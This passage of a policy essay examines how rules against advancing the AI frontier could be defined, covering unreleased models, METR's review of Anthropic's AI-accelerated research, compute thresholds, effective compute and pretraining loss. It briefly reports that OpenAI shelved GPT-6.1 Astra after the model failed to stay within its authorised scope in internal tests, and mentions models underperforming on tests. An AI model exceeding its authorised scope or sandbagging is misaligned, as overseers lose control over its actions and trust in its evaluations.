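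The case of Claude 3.5 Opus is much less certain. Anthropic had said it would release the model in 2024, then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, wrote in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished the model and that it performed well. By this account, Anthropic kept it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model, and to judge Sonnet's answers during training. The other explanation draws on reports by Bloomberg and The Information that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their recent large training runs.

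Anthropic did not confirm SemiAnalysis's account, and Amodei said in January 2025 that no larger model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The account was economically plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for 3.5 Sonnet, and a company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a cheaper one has little reason to sell the large one. But Understanding AI argued that Anthropic would have released a dramatically better model even at a high price, as OpenAI had just done with its $200-a-month subscription. That makes it doubtful that 3.5 Opus was far beyond the public frontier, whatever Anthropic used it for.

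Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview publicly in April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations. The model was a large step beyond Claude Opus 4.6, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged the step equal to several ordinary releases. Mythos Preview therefore very probably advanced the public frontier if models count once training ends, but did not if they count only on general release. It also affected rivals in a way that a secret model would not, because they could read about what it could do.

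OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, for further training. If so, it kept most of what the computation had produced. A rule about release would not apply to the base model until OpenAI sold something made from it. Shelving the product would not affect compliance with a rule about training, because any breach would already have happened.

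### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

These cases show that companies keep strong models unreleased, but not how much the models speed up research. Anthropic published one measure in September 2026, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its role.

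If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, projects would take 74 per cent as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain from the work Claude leads must be smaller, since Claude takes time and people have to supervise it. However, Claude also helps with much of the remaining 74 per cent, and the 26 per cent figure doesn't count that help.

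Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the figure anyway, projecting that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The share's rise from almost nothing over six months is a weak basis for this forecast, because the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

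### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR measured the speed of progress more directly. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and records of merged code. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

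The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the investigators judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

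METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which carries a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If the causes simply add together, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 by which the rate exceeds its old value. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so the share due to AI has grown.

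Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

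Estimates based on code have a similar weakness. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that an eightfold rise in merged code per day at Anthropic implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before the rise, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

METR's benchmark estimate avoids these problems but has others. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Models may have improved more slowly at messier work. The earlier period could also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look like acceleration. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. METR found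 no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so the public has METR's conclusions but only some of the reasons for them.

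Even if the result is accurate, it does not show what unreleased models contribute, because METR compared two periods and researchers in the later one used both released and unreleased models. Isolating the effect of the unreleased models would require comparing Anthropic's progress with what its staff could have achieved using only released models. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration to three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They can explain only the latest part of it, because the faster growth began in October 2025 and Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026.

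METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had estimated when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The data no longer fit that explanation when the internal models are included. Someone who tracks only released models may therefore miss a change in the frontier's pace as well as its current level.

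### How the verdict depends on the event

Suppose a company starts training a model in January, finishes in May, gives the model to its own researchers in June and releases it in October. Assume also that the margin is zero and the comparison group contains only other companies' models.

| Event | Company's model | Best released rival | Best rival, released or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, January | 155 (forecast) | 150 | 152 |
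| End of training, May | 155 | 153 | 156 |
| Internal deployment, June | 157 | 154 | 156 |
| Release, October | 157 | 158 | 160 |

The company advances the frontier at every event except release when it is compared only with released rivals. Compared with all rivals, released or not, it advances the frontier in January and June but not in May. It does so in June because better tools raised the model's score by two points after training had ended.

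Of the four rules, only the one about the start of training can prevent a stronger model from existing. But it has to rely on a forecast of the model's capability, and comparing that forecast with the frontier at the start of training makes the rule stricter than it looks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the public frontier rises by almost five points during a four-month training run. A company that only wants to match its rivals in May must therefore start a run in January that it expects to beat their January models by about five points. If the rule uses the January frontier, it forces the company to stay about five points behind. Using the expected May frontier would avoid this, but it would require a second forecast, which the company has an interest in making high.

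The end of training is easier to date, but a rule that applies only then can prevent only further use of the model. It is also open to dispute. OpenAI could say that it never finished GPT-6.1 Astra if it kept training the base model, and a company could avoid the rule indefinitely by always planning another round of post-training. Counting each saved version that staff can run would close this gap.

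Internal deployment is closer to the main danger, because a model starts to affect research when researchers begin using it. But companies introduce models in stages. A safety team may test a model for weeks before anyone uses it for ordinary work, and a few engineers may try it before the whole company gets access. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic pushed back the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, which allows for partial use before that date. A rule could define the event as the first time the model is used to improve another model, as Anthropic does with the 14-day wait it announced in November 2026.

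How a definition measures capability may matter as much as which event it counts. thezvi quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which called Model 2, a model the company planned to keep for internal use, "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". On the AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. thezvi suspected that this understated its value inside the company, because Anthropic might not have trained it in the broad range of skills that a product needs. If a rule required a two-point lead, Model 2 would not count as an advance on Mythos 5 even if the rule covered internal deployment. A model built to do AI research could speed up the race considerably without a notable score on a general index.

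### Whether to exempt unreleased models

The main argument for an exemption, which Anthropic itself makes, is that some safety research needs strong models. Keeping such a model private also limits competition, because customers can't leave a rival for a product that isn't on sale. The rival therefore loses no revenue and has less reason to hurry its next release.

Exempting unreleased models also gives a company a reason to withhold a model it finds dangerous after training. The company can still comply with a rule about release by withholding the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule about training would not provide this incentive, because the company would already have broken it.

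But these arguments support keeping a model for study more than using it to build a successor. A narrower exemption would allow safety research and forbid work on capabilities, but the two are hard to separate in practice. *Core views* lists Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with AI feedback, as alignment work, but also as an example of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback. The essay also mentions a long argument over whether an older technique, training models on people's ratings of their answers, was "really" safety research, given its commercial value. A company under the narrower exemption would have to settle such questions about its own projects, and would usually want them to count as safety research.

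The case against any exemption for unreleased models starts from the fact that they have the same capabilities whether or not anyone can buy them. Keeping a model from customers offers little protection if the danger is that the company loses control of it or uses it to build stronger ones. thezvi also quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies can run their models with vastly more computation than ordinary users can. A company's best internal system may therefore be well ahead of the public frontier even when it uses a model that the public can buy.

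Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. After seeing the private version of that risk report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. A reader of the public report would therefore probably have underestimated the pace, though this does not show that Anthropic misled anyone, since METR's own staff disagreed about how to read the data.

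Regular outside inspection would make an exemption easier to defend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* recommends periodic, industry-wide third-party assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, though it says METR's pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Inspection can't make everything public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may be right, though the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic. To avoid handing out the roadmap, an inspector could see the evidence and publish only a verdict that the company can't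 edit.

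## Training compute and effective compute

A capability-based rule that applies at the start of training has to rely on a forecast of how capable the model will be. A rule based on training compute doesn't, because a company plans the amount of compute before the run begins. A company also can't lower that amount by teaching the model to underperform on tests. Whether training compute can define an advance depends on how closely it tracks capability and on whether people can agree on what to count.

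### Counting operations

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. The usual approximation for pretraining a language model is

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens of text the model trains on.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 150 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (1.5×10^11) × 10^13, or 9×10^24 FLOP.

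Even this simple count depends on a convention. Some measuring software treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because chips usually do both in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, to match how chip specifications usually give peak speeds. Counting them as one would put the same run at 4.5×10^24 operations.

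A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they reach. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, discusses both methods. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second for 26 days, at 40 per cent of peak. The result is again about 9×10^24 operations. An outsider who guessed 45 per cent would get 1.01×10^25, which is just over the threshold in European law.

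### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the grades. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the example model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, it uses a further 2.4×10^24 FLOP.

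This omission used to matter very little. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for this kind of training could grow tenfold every four months, but did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

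Synthetic data makes training compute harder to count. If a larger model writes part of the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from computation outside its own training run. One could add only the compute used to generate the text, or also the compute used to train the larger model. Including the larger model's training could give a small model a very large compute total, and it would count that training again for every model that learned from the larger one.

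Developers also use a lot of compute for experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws on media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users.

Finally, a model can use more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart that had additional reasoning training and thinks for longer before answering. With a small amount of extra compute, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50 to 95. A change of that kind would barely count towards a limit on training FLOP.

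### Thresholds in law and policy

Several laws and proposals nonetheless use training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for the US federal government that combines a compute threshold with a financial one. The compute threshold is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

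| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption, which the developer can contest, that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Tests for four catastrophic risks, published safety documents, incident reports and independent evaluation |
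| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A transparency report for each new frontier model and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework |

These thresholds are fixed numbers, so none of them depends on whether a model leads its rivals. Anthropic's proposal comes closest to a comparison. It would require a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, when a company offers general access to a model that is materially more dangerous in some respect than its own earlier models.

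The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring compute defends thresholds as a useful proxy for capability until better measures mature, and suggests that compute could be one of several triggers for direct testing. A threshold for testing only has to catch most of the models worth testing, and a false alarm wastes only some of the evaluators' time. A rule against advancing the frontier needs a more accurate measure, because it has to rank the leading models correctly.

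### Whether more compute means a better model

GPT-5 took the lead on the ECI when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 did not advance the frontier as measured by training compute.

xAI's Grok 4 is an example of the opposite error. In September 2025 it had the largest published estimate of training compute, and Epoch AI put its training cost at around $500 million, but it is not on Epoch's list of models that have held the ECI record. A rule based on compute would have counted Grok 4 as an advance but not GPT-5, the opposite of the ECI result. Both comparisons rest on estimates because, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, developers often don't report these figures clearly.

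Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's efficiency to new post-training methods. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining spending to $20 million, leave post-training spending unchanged, and get the same overall performance. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company probably had under pressure from competitors.

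The mismatch went beyond these two models. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would amount to a 56-fold increase over the same period. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

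Counting the compute used for experiments could reverse the conclusion about GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's on this broader count, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. But experiments often help several models at once, so someone would have to divide the compute among them, and a company could assign most of it to a model it never released.

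Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to scale up post-training. Compute is probably a fairly good measure of capability while developers use similar methods. It fails as a measure when one of them finds a better method, and such a breakthrough is among the advances that people worried about racing would most want a rule to cover.

### Counting better methods as extra compute

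Effective compute is meant to correct for this. The definition is

**E = C × A**

C is again training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date. If A is 3, a training run achieves what would have taken three times as many operations with the methods of the reference date. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, A equals g^t after t years.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP and two years later trains another with the same number of operations but up-to-date methods. If efficiency triples each year, the efficiency multiplier A is 9 and the second run counts as 1.8×10^26 FLOP of effective compute. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, A is 36 and the same run counts as 7.2×10^26.

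The growth rate therefore matters a great deal, but researchers know it only roughly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates it by fitting a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data. The study modifies the usual equation so that each parameter and each token can count for more in later years, which gives growth rates for "effective parameters" and "effective data". Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, these two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

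The study's median estimate is a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The table converts these figures into yearly rates and applies them, along with the two rates used above, to the repeated run.

| Efficiency growth | Factor per year | Effective compute of the repeated run |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the interval | 1.8 | 6.4×10^25 |
| Median estimate | 2.7 | 1.4×10^26 |
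| First example | 3 | 1.8×10^26 |
| Second example | 6 | 7.2×10^26 |
| Fast end of the interval | 6.3 | 8.1×10^26 |

After two years, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly 13. A rule that forbade models above 10^26 in effective compute would permit the repeated run only at the slow end. Tripling each year is close to the median estimate, and sixfold growth a year is near the fast end but still compatible with the study.

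The estimate also covers only improvements in pretraining. The tenfold saving in Epoch's illustration came from post-training, so it would add to this trend. And an average for the whole field is a poor guide to any one company, which may have methods nobody else knows about. Two companies that each report 2×10^25 FLOP in the same month could differ severalfold in effective compute.

Researchers can avoid assuming a growth rate by estimating effective compute from performance. They first measure how a baseline family of models improves with more compute, then test the new model and calculate how much compute the baseline would have needed to match it. If the new model used twice the baseline's compute but performs as the baseline would with eight times as much, its effective compute is eight times the baseline's, and better methods account for a factor of four. Anthropic chose this approach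 for its safety policy.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through a model's performance, such as its loss on test data.

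Anthropic combined this interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one sixth of T, the effective compute at which it feared a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below T/6 and is next tested at four times that compute, just below two thirds of T, so Anthropic would still find the problem before the model became dangerous. With a threefold buffer, the warning would come at T/3, and a model that passed just below that point could reach about 1.33 T before its next test.

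The buffer was hard to establish in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy's update page that its tests in one domain were not designed to show a sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. The company also finished one round of tests three days late. It described the resulting risks as minimal and loosened both requirements.

Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold buffer but kept the fourfold trigger. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second condition was based on time because Anthropic had no metric for those improvements. Its effective compute figure was for pretrained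 models, so gains from new post-training methods could go uncounted for up to six months. The official in charge of the policy could order an assessment earlier. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model can improve substantially with less than a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal coding test, against 38 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. It scored 59.4 per cent on GPQA, compared with 50.4 for Opus and 53.6 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. It also led the ECI for 84 days. Anthropic judged that it fell short of the fourfold threshold, but voluntarily tested it for dangerous capabilities. Either the threshold was too high to catch an important advance, or effective compute failed to measure much of the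 improvement.

Anthropic applied the second version of the trigger to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new assessment. This finding is less surprising, since the company described the model as an incremental improvement. Anthropic again ran some automated tests anyway.

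The February 2026 rewrite removed the fourfold trigger. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number. This is more flexible than the old metric, which Anthropic had found hard to measure, but outsiders can no longer check the decision against a stated figure.

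Effective compute still appears in a footnote about the speed of progress. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic uses this calculation to explain when AI research would be speeding up dramatically, not to set a limit on any single model.

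All these triggers compare a model with Anthropic's own earlier ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) likewise writes that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its more capable Opus and Mythos models. The statement doesn't involve any other company's models, although it sounds like compliance with a frontier rule.

One could turn the trigger into a frontier rule by comparing a new model with the best rival and setting the margin, δ, at a factor of four. At the ninefold yearly progress in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. As of June 2026, no model since GPT-4 had held the ECI lead for even half that long, so this margin would be very generous and would probably have cleared almost every release. A factor of 1.5 would correspond to a little over two months, but efficiency estimates are too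 uncertain to measure it reliably.

### How accounting changes the verdict

The developer of the model from the start of this section might want to stay below 10^25 FLOP. A larger model with a trillion parameters generated 1.5 trillion tokens of the smaller model's training data, using 3×10^24 FLOP. Failed runs and experiments used another 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

| What the company counts | Total FLOP | Below 10^25? |
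|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0×10^24 | Yes |
| Also reinforcement learning | 1.14×10^25 | No |
| Also writing synthetic data | 1.44×10^25 | No |
| Also failed runs and experiments | 2.64×10^25 | No |

The broadest total is almost three times the narrowest. If the company also counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, the narrowest total would fall to 4.5×10^24, about a sixth of the broadest.

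The laws settle some of these choices, but in different ways. A recital of the EU AI Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. A company that wrote its own rule could choose whichever list suited its next model.

Effective compute adds further choices, because a company has to decide which tests represent performance. In 2024 Anthropic planned to combine several datasets, such as coding and science, with different weights. Suppose a new model performs as well as the baseline would with six times the compute in coding, but only twice the compute in science. If the two have equal weight, the geometric mean is 3.5 and the model stays below a fourfold trigger. If coding has twice the weight of science, which is also defensible,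 the mean is 4.2 and the model exceeds the trigger.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The forum post *FLOP around and find out* notes that the European and Californian thresholds rely entirely on what developers report, which would not be enough for a treaty between rival states. Its author has begun testing independent ways to estimate a run's FLOP on a machine with two graphics chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Better methods might eventually let inspectors confirm how many operations a data centre performed. Inspectors would still need a rule for assigning those operations to particular models, and access to the company's research to estimate how much each operation achieved.

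## Pretraining loss as a shared measure

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that its developer kept out of the training data. Better methods and bigger training runs both lower the loss, so nobody has to estimate effective compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set common limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

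Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He also wants shared norms for testing such models in place by the time anyone first uses them, including internally. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

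Pachocki's limit would be a fixed number, so it wouldn't matter which company reached it first. But the same measure could also work in a rule against leading. If L(m) is the loss of model m, then m advances the frontier if

**L(m) < min { L(r) : r in R(t) } − δ**

This is the general form turned upside down, because a lower loss is better.

### Calculating loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a test text of n tokens,

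**L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)**

**perplexity = e^L**

- p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the tokens before it.
- Σ means the sum over all n tokens.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is the average of these, about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

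OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is L. The main text of the essay doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but it equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss. Machine-learning software normally computes that loss with natural logarithms, so OpenAI's figures probably use them too. If the base were 2, a figure of 0.91 would mean a perplexity of 1.88 instead of 2.48, but the models would stay in the same order.

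Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in less space, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A loss of 0.91 nats per token equals 1.31 bits, and 0.76 nats equals 1.10 bits. A million tokens of the test text would therefore take up about 164 kilobytes with the first model and 137 with the second, not counting the models themselves.

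### OpenAI's figures

The table gives the losses in the essay, the perplexities they imply in natural units, and the abilities that Pachocki links to them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps |
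| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that nobody has identified |

The last row is a forecast. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not propose 0.68 to 0.70 as the limit.

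Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. He also thinks loss will stay informative longer than benchmarks do. Testing GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time. Loss on a fixed text doesn't saturate in the same way, although it can't fall forever.

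Loss is practical for a rule about training because it falls gradually during a run, so a company can check it and stop before reaching a limit. Companies can also forecast it fairly well. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff on how predictably test loss improves with scale. A company would therefore find it harder to claim that it had crossed a loss limit by accident than that it had taken a benchmark lead by accident.

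But Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. Whoever chose the first limit would have the same problem, so a limit of 0.72 might stop development well before a dangerous new ability appeared, or shortly after.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in mathematics came from the lower loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) accepts Pachocki's account of the results but asks how much of the correlation is due to everything about the models improving over time. One test would be to give two base models with different losses the same post-training and compare them on the same problems. The essay reports no such experiment, so the figures show only that lower loss and new abilities appeared together at one company, which is weaker evidence than Pachocki needs for his argument.

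### A small sample of one company's code

The test text is a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

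One clear advantage of private code is that a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the web. The OpenAI staff whom Lockwood quotes like their internal codebase as a test because they know it "is not out there".

However, thezvi reports that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average is then 0.02 over 10,000 independent tokens and 0.002 over a million. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so the true errors would be larger. Part of the error cancels when two models predict the same text, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A rule based on a lead of 0.01 would be much less reliable.

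OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. A change in training data could produce such a drop, for example if OpenAI had started training on more code that resembled its own. Pachocki attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Publishing the same curve for several other kinds of text would help show who is right.

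Even over a large sample of code, the average loss gives every token the same weight, so a closing bracket counts as much as a token that requires the model to understand an algorithm. If one token in a hundred requires such understanding, and the model's probability for these tokens rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the average loss falls by only 0.023. That improvement could matter more to a programmer than a larger fall spread over brackets and indentation.

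### What the measure misses between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

thezvi reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved greatly by other measures. GPT-5.2 Pro scores nearly 29 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, which is about two years of progress at the recent rate. A rule based on pretraining loss would have missed most of this improvement because it came from reasoning training and other post-training.

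GPT-4.5 also gives little support for using pretraining loss as a measure. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude Sonnet model. If he is right, OpenAI's largest advance in pretraining during those years did not produce the best coding model, even though OpenAI judges its pretraining by how well a model predicts code.

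Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. If a limit were based on loss alone, a company whose base model had reached it could stop pretraining and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning. The company would still comply while its products kept improving, perhaps for years. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to close this gap, but he does not specify them.

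Pretraining loss looks more useful as a measure from GPT-5.3 onward, when thezvi sees pretraining improving again, with a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. Loss would have shown these advances before post-training finished and before any commercial release.

### Comparing one company with another

Different companies' per-token losses are comparable only if their models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 320. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 400 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, the first model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.07.

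Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference:

**bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

Both models then score 0.385. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already reports its base model's results this way, on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics.

Tokenizers may also affect OpenAI's own curve. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 equals about 0.96 in the new tokens. A later model that scored 0.91 would then have improved by about 0.05, though the graph would show no change. The flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 might therefore hide some progress in pretraining, but probably far less than the progress in post-training.

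Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will do well on a test of code, and one trained on more prose may do better on novels and news. A score that combined several kinds of text would depend on how much weight each kind was given, as effective compute does.

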